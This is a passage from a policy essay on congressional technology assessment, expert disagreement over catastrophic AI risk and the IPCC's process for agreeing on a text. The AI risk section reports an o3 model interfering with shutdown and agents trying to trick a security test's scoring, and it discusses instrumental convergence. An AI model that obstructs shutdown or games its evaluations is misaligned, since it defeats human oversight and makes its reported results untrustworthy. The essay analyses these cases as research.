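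Congress imposed a temporary moratorium on the expansion while it considered the evidence, instead of letting the expansion go ahead until the evidence was complete. The executive opposed the moratorium, and OTA's report gave Congress a technical reason to impose it. Some members may have opposed the expansion anyway, but the order of events is consistent with the advice having mattered. Congress later drew on OTA's findings again when it restricted private employers' use of polygraphs.

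### Why Congress closed OTA

Republicans won control of both chambers in the 1994 elections and promised to shrink the government. Ron Packard, who chaired the House subcommittee responsible for Congress's own budget, called OTA's closure "legislative rightsizing". By closing it, Republicans could show that they had started their cuts with Congress itself, though the saving was trivial, at about $22 million a year.

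Packard's stated reason was duplication. He admitted that OTA had done a good job, but said the Congressional Research Service (CRS), the General Accounting Office (now the Government Accountability Office, or GAO) and others could do the same work. Duplication alone would have been easy to fix. Amo Houghton, a Republican, proposed moving OTA's functions to the CRS with 50 fewer jobs and a budget of $15 million. The House adopted a transfer, but the Senate's appropriations committee said the transfer would substantially harm the CRS, and Congress did not enact it.

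The most common complaint about OTA, even among its supporters, was that it was slow. Robert Walker, a Republican who had chaired the House Committee on Science, said that its reports often came well after Congress had made its decision. This is a serious criticism of a body meant to provide early warning. Part of the delay came from the wide consultation and outside review that made its reports credible, so a faster OTA might have been easier to attack.

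The accusation of bias was strongest over missile defence. In 1984 OTA published a study in which the physicist Ashton Carter questioned President Reagan's plan for a shield against ballistic missiles. The Heritage Foundation said that OTA had put discrediting the plan ahead of objective analysis, and reported that experts at the missile defence programme's office and at Los Alamos National Laboratory doubted the study's accuracy. OTA's director asked three analysts to review the study, and they advised him not to withdraw it. Heritage described all three as unsympathetic to missile defence. Rush Holt, a physicist who served in Congress, later said OTA had simply found that the technology "wouldn't work as claimed".

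Carter's study could have been correct and still have damaged OTA politically. An agency can stay neutral between policy options more easily when the parties disagree about costs or values than when one party's main proposal may be physically impossible. In that case, an honest assessment favours one side, and a review by experts whom the other side distrusts won't end the dispute.

The change of majority and the search for symbolic cuts explain why OTA was closed in 1995 better than anger over its missile defence work does. Senator Jesse Helms called that work "pernicious and distorted" in 1988, yet OTA's budget, adjusted for inflation, peaked in 1992. Its reputation for bias probably explains why so few members of the new majority wanted to save it. Democrats had controlled the House, and therefore its committees, for OTA's entire existence. Committee chairs had made many of the requests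 for OTA studies, so Republicans did not have equal use of the agency, although they held as many seats on its board as Democrats.

The strategy Bimber describes may also have weakened the agency's support in Congress, because few members could credit a political victory to an agency that never said they were right.

### What replaced it

Congress stopped funding OTA but never repealed the 1972 Act, so it could revive the agency by appropriating money and appointing a board. Instead it has relied mainly on the CRS, which answers questions from individual members, and on GAO. GAO began a pilot technology assessment in 2002, on the use of biometrics at the border, but had published only 16 such assessments by April 2020. In 2019 it created a larger Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics team. Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* reports that the team has grown from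 49 people to more than 100. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, told Transformer that the team is "better than nothing" but not a full replacement for OTA.

European parliaments built offices of their own while OTA still existed, and kept them.

| Body | Who chooses the topics | Who does the work | Main products |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAO's science and technology team | Mainly congressional committees | Permanent staff and outside experts | Technology assessments, audits and technical advice |
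| Congressional Research Service | Members and committees | Permanent staff | Reports, briefings and quick answers |
| Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (Britain, 1989) | A board of parliamentarians and outside experts | Advisers and visiting doctoral students | Short briefing notes |
| Office of Technology Assessment at the Bundestag (Germany, 1990) | The parliament's research committee | A research institute under contract | Long studies |
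| Science and Technology Options Assessment (European Parliament, 1987) | A panel of members | Mostly outside researchers | Studies with policy options |

The German office published a study of generative AI about six months after the launch of ChatGPT, according to Transformer. That weakens the claim that parliamentary assessment is always too slow, though a quick report does not necessarily lead to an early law. The comparison with Washington is also imperfect, because civil servants in the ministries develop much more of the policy in parliamentary systems. Congress writes its own laws, so it needs more expertise and has fewer people elsewhere who can supply it.

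### The 2019 review

In 2018 Congress commissioned a review of the scientific advice it receives from the National Academy of Public Administration, a nonprofit that studies government. The review found that Congress increasingly needed expertise but was losing the capacity to use it. Committee staff fell by 38 percent between 1981 and 2015, and hearings by 63 percent over a similar period. R Street's *Rebuilding a Technology Assessment Office in Congress* (2018) adds that Congress had cut the Congressional Research Service by 29 percent and the Government Accountability Office by 41 percent since 1985.

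The review recommended strengthening both agencies and creating an Office of the Congressional Science and Technology Advisor, which would help committees recruit specialists and watch for emerging issues. The aim was to improve "absorptive capacity", the review's term for Congress's ability to understand and use the advice it already receives. This capacity matters because a committee with nobody who can read a technical assessment gains little from receiving more of them.

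Supporters of OTA had hoped for the panel's endorsement but did not get it, as Thomas (2019) noted in *Study Complicates Campaign to Revive Congressional Technology Office*. One panel member, Michael McCord, testified that they had not recommended reviving OTA partly because Congress had chosen for 25 years not to do so, which raised doubts about whether support would last. The panel had not found OTA worse than its own proposal. Its doubt about lasting support is a fair political judgement, since an advisory body is of little use if the next majority abolishes it.

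### How Congress hears about AI

In autumn 2023, Senator Chuck Schumer and three colleagues held nine closed forums where senators heard from executives, researchers, union leaders and civil rights advocates about AI. One forum dealt with catastrophic scenarios. At the first, Schumer asked whether government should have a role in regulating AI, and by his account everyone raised a hand. That agreement was too vague to guide a law. In May 2024, the four senators published a roadmap that called for much more spending on AI research and left most of the legislation to committees.

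The forums brought experts together, but an assessment also requires someone without a stake in the outcome to check what the experts say. Rep. Mark Takano's office (2023) published a warning from members of Congress that gaps in their expertise made it easy for companies to fill that role. Transformer reports the same problem three years later. Congressional offices rely on company briefings and on privately funded fellows, who can be very capable but usually leave. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, which trains congressional staff, says that aides come to him because their boss "wants to do something on AI" and has given them no other direction. Meta alone spent $26 million on lobbying in 2025, more than OTA's entire budget in its last full year, before adjusting for inflation.

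Several proposals would give Congress more help of its own:

- On 29 October 2026, four House Democrats and one Republican, Jay Obernolte, introduced a bill to revive OTA as the Congressional Office of Technology. According to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Bill Seeks to Revive Congressional Technology Office*, any member could ask for technical help and get an answer within 14 days. Full assessments would still need the board's approval. The board would have to balance requests from the two parties as far as practicable, and publish an annual count.
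- The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology's *Tech FUTURES Act of 2026* (2026) is a draft bill that would establish GAO's team in law for ten years, with $13.4 million a year.
- The commission's other draft, the *Tech CONNECT Act of 2026*, would create the adviser's office that the 2019 review proposed. Leaders of technology companies would contribute to its monthly briefings, so it could reproduce some of the dependence it is supposed to reduce.

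The October bill addresses the complaints that helped close OTA. Quick answers would deal with the slowness, and the published count would show whether one party was getting most of the help. The bill's main weakness is funding. FedScoop's *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress' tech expertise office is underway* notes that the bill specifies no funding and that the latest request was for $6 million. OTA's final budget would be worth about $45 million today, and Zach Graves, who co-wrote R Street's earlier work on the subject, told Transformer that an equivalent would now cost closer to $100 million. With $6 million, Congress could fund a small office that answers questions, but not one that also carries out many long studies.

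Earlier attempts to restore OTA's funding also failed. The House approved $6 million for OTA in its version of the 2020 budget, but the final law left it out. Takano, Beyer and Casten (2025) asked for the same sum for 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Branch* (2026) does not list OTA among the bodies in the 2027 funding bill. Funding for GAO, the existing substitute, has also been at risk. In 2025 the House Appropriations Committee approved cutting it by about half, which the Senate's rival bill did not match. In May 2026 the committee voted 33 to 27 against giving GAO extra money.

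If the October bill did not pass in the roughly two months before the congressional session ended, its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, and Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that party leaders have discussed a special panel on AI. Some incoming committee heads are lobbying against the panel to protect their own authority. New sources of advice can threaten people in Congress for reasons unrelated to the quality of the advice.

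### What officials say about catastrophic risk

Better advice will change little if officials already accept the warnings and fail to act for other reasons. To investigate this, Nathan and Hyams interviewed 16 people who worked on the governance of AI or biotechnology for *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk* (2021). Some were civil servants in the British government, the US Congress, the United Nations and the European Commission. Others worked for companies or civil society groups. The interviews, held from late 2019 into 2020, were about hazards "ruinous, or terminal, to the whole of humanity".

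Many of those interviewed had doubts about existing arrangements, and several thought that governments would improve them only after a disaster. One adviser, an epidemiologist, predicted in late 2019 that something would happen with pandemics and that the need to prepare would then be obvious, but it would be too late. Several blamed incentives. The epidemiologist said that public health agencies struggle to get steady funding because they work on the health of the whole population instead of on discrete events, and people see emergencies as unpredictable exceptions. A former government researcher blamed a lack of time, comparing lawmakers to "single parents with three jobs".

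These answers suggest that officials' attention is often scarcer than expert agreement, and that a small intervention can sometimes work. One interviewee persuaded a senior aide to a member of Congress to take a catastrophic risk more seriously. The aide then helped change a few words in a directive, which committed a significant amount of money to ethics research on the subject. Persuading the aide was enough, without a consensus among scientists. According to the interviewee, the member didn't really care about the issue or understand it.

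One interviewee thought the term "global catastrophic risk" frightened senior leaders, and preferred "tail end risk mitigation". Another hoped that in a few years a general would hear the first term without thinking of a "doomsday prepper". These comments partly support Litfin's view that framing affects which experts get a hearing.

Nathan and Hyams found their sixteen interviewees through trusted contacts and their recommendations, so the sample can't represent policymakers in general, and they don't claim it does. People who try to influence policy may also overestimate their own effect. The interviews took place before the recent public warnings from AI companies, so officials may now be more familiar with the subject, but the complaint about time is less likely to be out of date.

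### Whether advice changes votes

Much of the evidence in OTA's favor shows that people valued it. In a 1990 survey of congressional staff, half called it very useful and nobody said it was not useful. A 1993 study by the American Enterprise Institute and the Brookings Institution found that members of both parties considered it highly credible. Neither result shows that OTA led Congress to vote differently or sooner.

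The most memorable example counts against OTA as a source of early action. In 1993 it warned that 100 kilograms of anthrax, released over Washington in the right weather, could kill up to three million people. Members of Congress cited the report at a hearing in November 2001, after someone had sent anthrax through the post and killed several people. The report was still useful eight years later, when OTA no longer existed, but Congress looked for it only after the attacks.

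Asking for a study can delay a decision, since a chair who wants to avoid a vote can say the committee should wait for the results. Congress can prevent this by suspending the activity during the study, as it did with the polygraph moratorium, but it needs the votes.

It is hard to tell from OTA's closure how the office affected Congress, because a new majority took over in the same year and either event could have caused any change in how Congress dealt with technology. Comparing bills that had an OTA report with bills that had none would also be misleading, because committees asked for reports on subjects they already cared about. A revived office could provide a better test. If members requested more long briefings than it could give, it could choose among the requests by lottery, and researchers could then compare the actions of members who got a briefing with those of members who didn't.

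## What AI experts agree and disagree about

An office briefing Congress on catastrophic AI risk could not report a single expert view, because leading researchers disagree about whether people could lose control of AI systems, how soon that might happen and what to do about it. Some think debating these questions distracts people from harm that AI already does. Surveys measure how common some of these opinions are, but the results depend heavily on who answers and what counts as a catastrophe.

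### Systems that people cannot control

Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, explained in *Human Compatible* (2019) how control could fail. Engineers give a machine an objective, and it searches for the best way to achieve it. If the objective leaves out something people care about, a capable enough machine may destroy that thing along the way. It will also have a reason to stop people from switching it off, even if nobody programmed it to want to survive, because it can't achieve the objective once it is off. Systems with very different goals tend to need the same things, such as resources and continued operation, which researchers call instrumental convergence.

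Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yann LeCun for work on neural networks, also fear a loss of control. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* reports that Hinton said in September 2026 that a 10 percent chance of AI killing everyone within a decade "doesn't seem an unreasonable estimate", though he added that nobody knows how to estimate it. He argues that people have never built anything smarter than themselves, and that such a system could do enormous damage through persuasion, engineered viruses or cyberattacks. Bengio worries most about systems that act instead of only answering questions. He used to think very capable AI was at least decades away, and now thinks it may be a few years away.

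People could also lose control without any AI system seizing it. In the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026), David Krueger, who runs the nonprofit Evitable, says people already delegate decisions to AI, including whom to kill in a war, and hand over more power as AI automates more of the economy. On this account, the danger builds through many choices that each look sensible.

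### Why others doubt it

LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks language models are the wrong kind of system to worry about. They learn to predict text, and he argues that this doesn't give them a good enough model of the physical world to plan in it, however large they become. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) he proposed a different design, in which a machine predicts the effects of its actions and chooses the ones that best meet its objectives. Designers would fix some of those objectives permanently, which he thinks could keep the machine safe. He also denies that intelligence brings a desire to dominate. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists his estimate of the chance of disaster as below 0.01 percent.

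These are separate claims, and the second is harder to defend. Even if language models never become dangerous, LeCun's proposed machine would pursue objectives that people wrote, and Russell worries that people will leave something out of them.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor divide the spread of a technology into three stages: inventing a method, building products with it, and adopting those products. Adoption is slow because firms, workers and regulators have to change how they operate. Factories, for example, took decades to reorganise around electricity. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect people to have time to notice and correct failures. In their view, a system that followed instructions in a destructively literal way would fail at small tasks long before anyone trusted it with important ones.

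The linguist Emily Bender and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru reject the framing of AI as a catastrophic risk and argue that talk of uncontrollable machines hides who is responsible for the harm AI does. In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), they and their co-authors described a language model as a system that strings words together according to patterns in its training data, without reference to meaning. When an open letter in 2023 called for a pause in AI development, they replied that the harm comes from the people and companies who build and deploy these systems. The harms they named were the exploitation of workers, the taking of data, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power.

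Fear of extinction doesn't seem to draw researchers' attention away from these harms, since far more of them worry about disinformation than about rogue AI. The objection applies more strongly to legislators because they have less time, as the officials Nathan and Hyams interviewed made clear.

### What published researchers said

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. In 2023 it invited about 20,000 people who had published at six leading venues, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) analysed answers from 2,778 of them, about one in seven. One question asked how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the 1,321 people who answered it gave a median of 5 percent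 and a mean of 16.2 percent. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very high probabilities.

Another version of the question asked about the same outcome caused specifically by people's inability to control AI. The median answer was 10 percent, twice as high as for the first version. Loss of control is only one of the ways AI could cause the outcome, so the answers can't all be settled beliefs about probability.

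The low response rate would skew the results if researchers worried about AI were more likely to reply. Grace and colleagues found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates, which is some reassurance but doesn't show what the people who didn't respond think. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that one of them, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined because he thought many of them assumed the existential-risk perspective.

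AI Impacts ran its next survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that it sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 responses, about 10 percent, of which it analysed 1,580. The median answer to the general question had doubled to 10 percent. Across all versions of the question, 51 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance and 26 percent gave at least 25 percent. A quarter gave 1 percent or less, according to the quartiles in Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*

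The doubling overstates how much opinion changed. Many people answer in round numbers, so a small shift can move the median straight from 5 to 10. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) notes that between 38 and 51 percent of respondents in the 2023 survey, depending on the question, had already given at least a 10 percent chance. The mean rose by only about two points, to 18.3 percent. The survey also can't show how researchers reacted to events in 2025 or 2026.

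The only recent figures on how researchers see the risk from self-improving AI are weak. From 1 to 9 October 2026, the publication Cybernews polled 103 people who had published or contributed to AI papers. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 30 percent found it very plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33 percent found it somewhat plausible. Nearly 40 percent wanted to slow the development of the most advanced systems. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, apparently describing the same poll, puts support for slowing or stopping at more than half. Even a random sample of 103 would have a margin of error of about 10 points, and respondents could have taken "plausible" to mean any probability from 1 to 90 percent.

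Researchers give a very different impression when they answer an open question. A University College London team surveyed 4,260 AI researchers in the summer of 2024, according to Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025). *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) describes the study. Only 3 percent named existential risk as their main concern. Karanam concludes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that they mostly aren't concerned about it. That goes too far, as Portfolio points out, because someone can think extinction is 10 percent likely and still worry more about something happening now.

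### Forecasters who debated and stayed apart

In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tested whether discussion would narrow the disagreement between 11 people concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, and found that it did so only slightly. The concerned participants were all experts in relevant fields, while most of the sceptics were "superforecasters", people with unusually accurate records on questions about politics and current affairs. After they had read each other's arguments and debated for weeks, the concerned group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25 to 20 percent, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent.

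*Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025) presents the project as a test of the limits of this kind of collaboration. Vox's *Why can’t anyone agree on how dangerous AI will be?* (2024) attributes the remaining gap between the groups to different expectations about the long-term future and a dispute about who has the burden of proof. But the groups were much closer when asked about the next thousand years and a wider range of bad outcomes, including a large fall in population or very low well-being, with medians of 30 percent for the sceptics and 40 percent for the concerned group. The wider definition explains some of that convergence, but the longer period probably matters too. Many of the sceptics seem to have been more doubtful that disaster would come this century than that it could ever come.

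The Forecasting Research Institute also runs a large standing panel of experts and superforecasters. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes the panel's survey of May and June 2026, which asked about an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than 10 percent of the world's population within five years. The median expert put the chance of this by 2100 at 2 percent if AI progress up to 2030 is slow, and at 10 percent if it is rapid, with AI matching or surpassing the best people at both mental and physical work. In the rapid case, the median chance by 2050 was 5 percent. Hinton's figure is much more pessimistic, since he was talking about the death of everyone within ten years.

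*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Delphi study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the University of Queensland, produced much more alarming headlines. In a Delphi study, experts give estimates anonymously, read each other's reasons and then revise their estimates. In this one, 272 experts rated 24 risks over three rounds in late 2025. They gave 18 of the risks a more than 10 percent chance of catastrophic outcomes by 2030 if nothing changed. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, the experts came from 37 countries, and five risks stayed above 10 percent even with cost-effective safeguards.

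The study defined a catastrophe as a loss of more than $100 billion, a million deaths, or comparable damage to something like democracy, so it doesn't measure the risk of extinction. Americans reported nearly $21 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, and five years at that rate would exceed $100 billion. If AI made fraud much more common, it could cause a catastrophe by the study's definition without killing anyone.

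| Who answered | Outcome | By when | Median estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment | No date | 5% |
| Published AI researchers, December 2024 | The same | No date | 10% |
| Concerned experts, 2023 | Existential catastrophe | 2100 | 20% |
| Sceptical forecasters, 2023 | Existential catastrophe | 2100 | 0.12% |
| Expert panel, 2026, if AI progress is slow | Death of over 10% of people within five years | 2100 | 2% |
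| Expert panel, 2026, if AI progress is rapid | The same | 2100 | 10% |

The Delphi result is missing from the table because it gives separate figures for 24 risks, several of which could occur together.

### Mechanism: tools or agents

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked people directly about the reasons for their disagreement, which surveys of probability estimates don't show. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at a leading machine learning conference, and 111 replied. Their answers fell into two clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think that risks were overstated and that anyone could turn off a misbehaving system. People who saw it as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control.

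Of the respondents, 51 percent expected such drives to emerge, 37 percent thought future AIs would be tools without goals of their own, and 35 percent agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". AI researchers were thus divided on whether the basic mechanism exists, whereas chemists in the ozone dispute of 1987 agreed on most of the mechanism behind ozone loss.

Field suggests that sceptics may simply not know the safety literature. According to the abstract, only 21 percent of respondents had heard of instrumental convergence, but in the results 21 percent knew it fairly well or better, and 63 percent had at most heard the name. Respondents who knew the concept better were less likely to believe that risks are overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, which accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in that belief. Some of that correlation may arise because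 people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about it. When Field had respondents read a short passage about AI, including a warning by Russell, their opinions hardly changed. A few minutes' reading is a weak test, but the result doesn't support the idea that sceptics only need to hear the argument.

Since Field's survey, experiments have made the strongest version of the "tool" view harder to defend. In 2025 Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies AI risks, gave OpenAI's o3 model a set of maths problems and warned it that its computer would shut down partway through. In 79 of 100 runs, o3 interfered with the shutdown and kept working. When Palisade told it to allow the shutdown, it still interfered in seven runs. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind then found that the behaviour disappeared once the instructions made clear that shutting down took priority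 over the problems.

This looks more like a conflict between two instructions than a survival instinct. But Russell's mechanism can work without a survival instinct, because it requires only a task that a shutdown would interrupt. The experiments show that today's systems can obstruct a shutdown and that a clearer instruction can prevent them from doing so. They don't show whether clearer instructions will still be enough for a much more capable system, which is what Russell and LeCun disagree about.

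The evidence has also weakened LeCun's claim about language models. The Los Angeles Times reports that AI systems have solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades. LeCun can reply that the latest systems add many other components to a language model and still understand little about the physical world. That reply supports his theory of intelligence, but it is less reassuring about safety, because a system can attack a computer network without understanding the physical world very well.

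### Magnitude: small differences that multiply

Experts who accept the mechanism can still disagree widely about how likely a catastrophe is, because several things have to go wrong. Suppose there are three steps: developers build systems with goals nobody intended, the systems acquire the means to do mass harm, and people fail to stop them in time. Someone who thinks each step is 60 percent likely, given the ones before it, would put the chance of catastrophe at about 22 percent. Someone who says 11 percent for each would put it at 0.13 percent. A five- or sixfold difference at each step is therefore enough to produce roughly the gap between the concerned and sceptical forecasters.

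Estimates from well-known individuals are even harder to compare. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects several from people who work or have worked at AI companies. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic gives extinction more than a 10 percent chance within a decade. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts it at about 50 percent but gives no date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly puts it at 70 percent within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Williams could be more optimistic than Irving overall if he expects governments to act.

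The behavioural evidence has done little to narrow the range of these estimates, because it concerns the first step far more than the other two. But the exact figure may matter less to a government than whether it exceeds the threshold for action, such as the 2 percent in the earlier example. In the December 2024 survey, at least half of the researchers gave a number well above 2 percent, and at least a quarter gave one below it.

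### Timing

The December 2024 respondents gave a 50 percent chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. The estimate had been 2047 a year earlier and 2061 in 2016. But when the 2024 respondents were asked when machines would be able to automate every occupation, they answered 2098. The two questions differ, but it is hard to see how the outcomes could be 56 years apart. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists such framing effects among the main weaknesses of expert surveys.

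Better evidence may come from whether AI speeds up AI research, because a system that helps build its successor could shorten the time people have to respond. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), researchers at Anthropic estimated that the company's Claude Mythos Preview model made them about four times as productive, though that is probably an overestimate. In a comparison of research decisions, the model beat human researchers 64 percent of the time in April 2026, compared with 50 percent for models from the year before. This is evidence that AI now contributes to AI research, but it doesn't show that progress will keep accelerating, because that also depends on computing power and on how much harder each improvement is to find.

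The disagreement about timing is the most likely to resolve itself. The expert panel's estimates differ fivefold between slow and rapid progress, and by 2030 it will be clear which of the two happened. That is little comfort to anyone who shares the fears of alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*).

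### Remedy

AI researchers largely agree about remedies, contrary to Hanania's conclusion from the spread of estimates that the field "can't agree on anything". In the December 2024 survey, 72 percent of researchers wanted more research on AI safety. In Field's survey, 77 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and only 17 percent thought that safety work often slows progress and wastes time. But the agreement is shallow, since 43 percent of Field's respondents also thought that catastrophic risks were generally overstated. At least a fifth of respondents must therefore have thought both that the risks were overstated and that technical researchers should be concerned about them.

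Experts do not agree on costly measures such as slowing AI development. When asked what pace of development over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34 percent of the December 2024 respondents chose a faster pace, 34 percent a slower one and 29 percent the current one.

These accounts also lead to different priorities. If Russell is right, developers need to prove their systems are controllable before they build more powerful ones. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather make society resilient, for instance by improving defences against cyberattacks, and they oppose restricting powerful models to a few companies because that concentrates power. Bender and Gebru want companies to disclose their training data, label synthetic media and answer for what their products do. All of them could support, for different reasons, a rule that made companies report what their systems are and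 how they fail, but they would disagree about requiring a licence to train a large model.

### What would count as an ozone hole

Ozone chemists could measure a reaction rate in the laboratory and put it into equations whose general form everyone accepted. The nearest equivalent for AI is how often a model breaks its instructions in a standard test. If that happens in one task in 10,000 and people give the model 10 million tasks a day, there will be 1,000 violations a day, but no accepted equation converts them into a probability of catastrophe. Chlorine also reacts with ozone in the same way every year, while the rate of violations changes with every new model and with the wording of the instructions, as the shutdown experiments showed.

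The closest AI equivalent to the observed ozone hole is the incident of July 2026, when about 700 OpenAI agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a security test. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that investigators found the agents had mainly been trying to work out how the test was scored and to trick it. Russell could cite this as a clear example of a system pursuing an objective by means nobody intended. Narayanan and Kapoor could call it a security failure that people found and corrected, and Bender and Gebru could blame the company that ran the test for containing it badly.

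Scientists could choose between the rival explanations of the ozone hole because each predicted something different about the air over Antarctica. Choosing between the accounts of AI would require predictions that differ in the same way. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, incidents should become rarer or milder at companies that learn from them. If Russell is right, incidents should become harder to detect and contain as models improve, even at careful companies. A public record of incidents, detailed enough to compare them, could eventually show which is happening.

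Such evidence might still not persuade people. The forecasters in the 2023 project looked for events before 2030 that would bring the two sides closer together. One of the best was a conclusion by independent evaluators that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The forecasters expected this to close only about 5 percent of the gap, or 1 percentage point out of 20. But they were predicting how their own minds would change, and a real event may sway people more than they expect, as DuPont's sudden reversal in 1988 suggests.

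### Who counts as an expert

Field's survey used a five-point scale, where 1 meant strong disagreement, to measure agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated. Safety researchers averaged 1.6, academics 3.3 and people in industry 3.6. A government that consulted only safety researchers would hear a near-consensus, but the survey included only ten, most from the fellowship programme that funded it. People also tend to go into safety research because they are already worried, and self-selection can have a very large effect. At a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the audience's average estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment was 50.5 percent before anyone had spoken, about three times the average among AI researchers in 2023.

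Other groups have different weaknesses. Researchers who publish on machine learning know how the systems work, but that doesn't make them good at predicting how societies respond. Émile Torres, a philosopher quoted in Jimmys Post's *There's a 5% chance of AI causing humans to go extinct*, says that many AI experts have a poor record of forecasting even their own field. Grace and colleagues reply that the forecasts in the 2016 survey were fairly accurate. Superforecasters have the best forecasting records, but they earned them on questions that resolve within a few years and usually have precedents.

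Employees of AI companies see systems before anyone else, but they have money and careers at stake. AI Impacts thinks its survey underrepresents them because their companies now publish less. Palisade has released interviews with 12 current and former employees, several of whom spoke openly about extinction, but it found them through its own contacts and says they aren't representative. One of them, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind, told viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI company pays her.

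Some experts decline to give a number. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* describes a newspaper's poll of 50 Nordic researchers and other experts on the risk of extinction or a comparable loss of control before 2050. Three mathematics professors in Gothenburg put the risk at 60 to 80 percent, others said it was low, and a third group said nobody knows enough to estimate it. A median estimate leaves out this last group, but its answer matters for policy because Gardiner's first condition for planning around the worst case was that reliable probabilities are lacking.

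Climate scientists were fairly clearly the people to ask about the cause of global warming, but no single profession covers the whole chain of events that could lead from an AI model to a catastrophe. Machine learning researchers are best placed to judge whether systems will pursue unintended goals. Specialists in biology and computer security know more about what such systems could do in those fields, and people who study governments and companies can judge whether anyone would intervene in time. Surveys have mostly asked each group for one number covering the whole chain.

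## International scientific assessments of AI

The organisers of a scientific assessment can divide that chain among specialists from several fields, asking each to write about the parts they know. The specialists then have to turn their opinions into sentences a minister can use, which is hard when they disagree.

One way for a panel to reach agreement is to weaken a claim until everyone accepts it. Suppose half of a panel puts the chance of a catastrophe at 0.1 percent and the other half puts it at 10 percent. All of them could sign a statement that the chance is at least 0.1 percent. But the government needs to know whether the chance exceeds the 2 percent threshold in the earlier example, and only half the panel could sign a statement that it does. The panel could report both estimates instead, but then the government would have to decide whom to believe.

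### How the IPCC agrees on a text

The IPCC has the best-known procedure for this. Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, describes much of it as a model for AI researchers. It has five main steps:

1. **Selection.** Governments and organisations nominate experts. A bureau picks authors from among them for their expertise, and for a balance of regions, sexes, institutions and disciplines.
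2. **Drafting.** The authors work in three groups, on the physical science, the effects of climate change and ways to limit it. They settle differences by discussion instead of voting.
3. **Review.** Outside experts comment on a first draft, and experts and governments comment on a second.
4. **Calibrated language.** Authors use words with fixed meanings. "Likely" means a probability of at least 66 percent, "very likely" at least 90 percent and "extremely likely" at least 95 percent. A separate scale of confidence reflects how much evidence there is and how well it agrees.
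5. **Approval.** Government delegates go through the summary for policymakers line by line until nobody objects. The authors are there to stop changes that contradict the full report.

Because the IPCC's likelihood terms have fixed meanings, changes in its wording show how much its confidence has changed. In 2001 it said humans were "likely" the main cause of recent warming, which left up to a one in three chance that they were not, and by 2013 it had moved to "extremely likely", which lowered that chance to at most one in 20.

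Line-by-line approval makes it awkward for a government to dispute the science later, because its own delegates accepted every line. It also tends to make the wording more cautious, since one objection can hold up a sentence and the easiest way to satisfy the objector is to soften or delete it. In 2014, for example, governments approving a summary removed graphs that grouped countries' emissions by income.

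Scientists can be too cautious even without pressure from governments. The IPCC's 2007 report projected that seas would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century. That range excluded any future acceleration in ice flow from Greenland and Antarctica, because the authors thought they knew too little to estimate it. The next report included an estimate and projected a rise of 26 to 82 centimetres. The 2007 authors had disclosed the omission, but a coastal planner who used only their range would have prepared for too small a rise.

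### The International AI Safety Report

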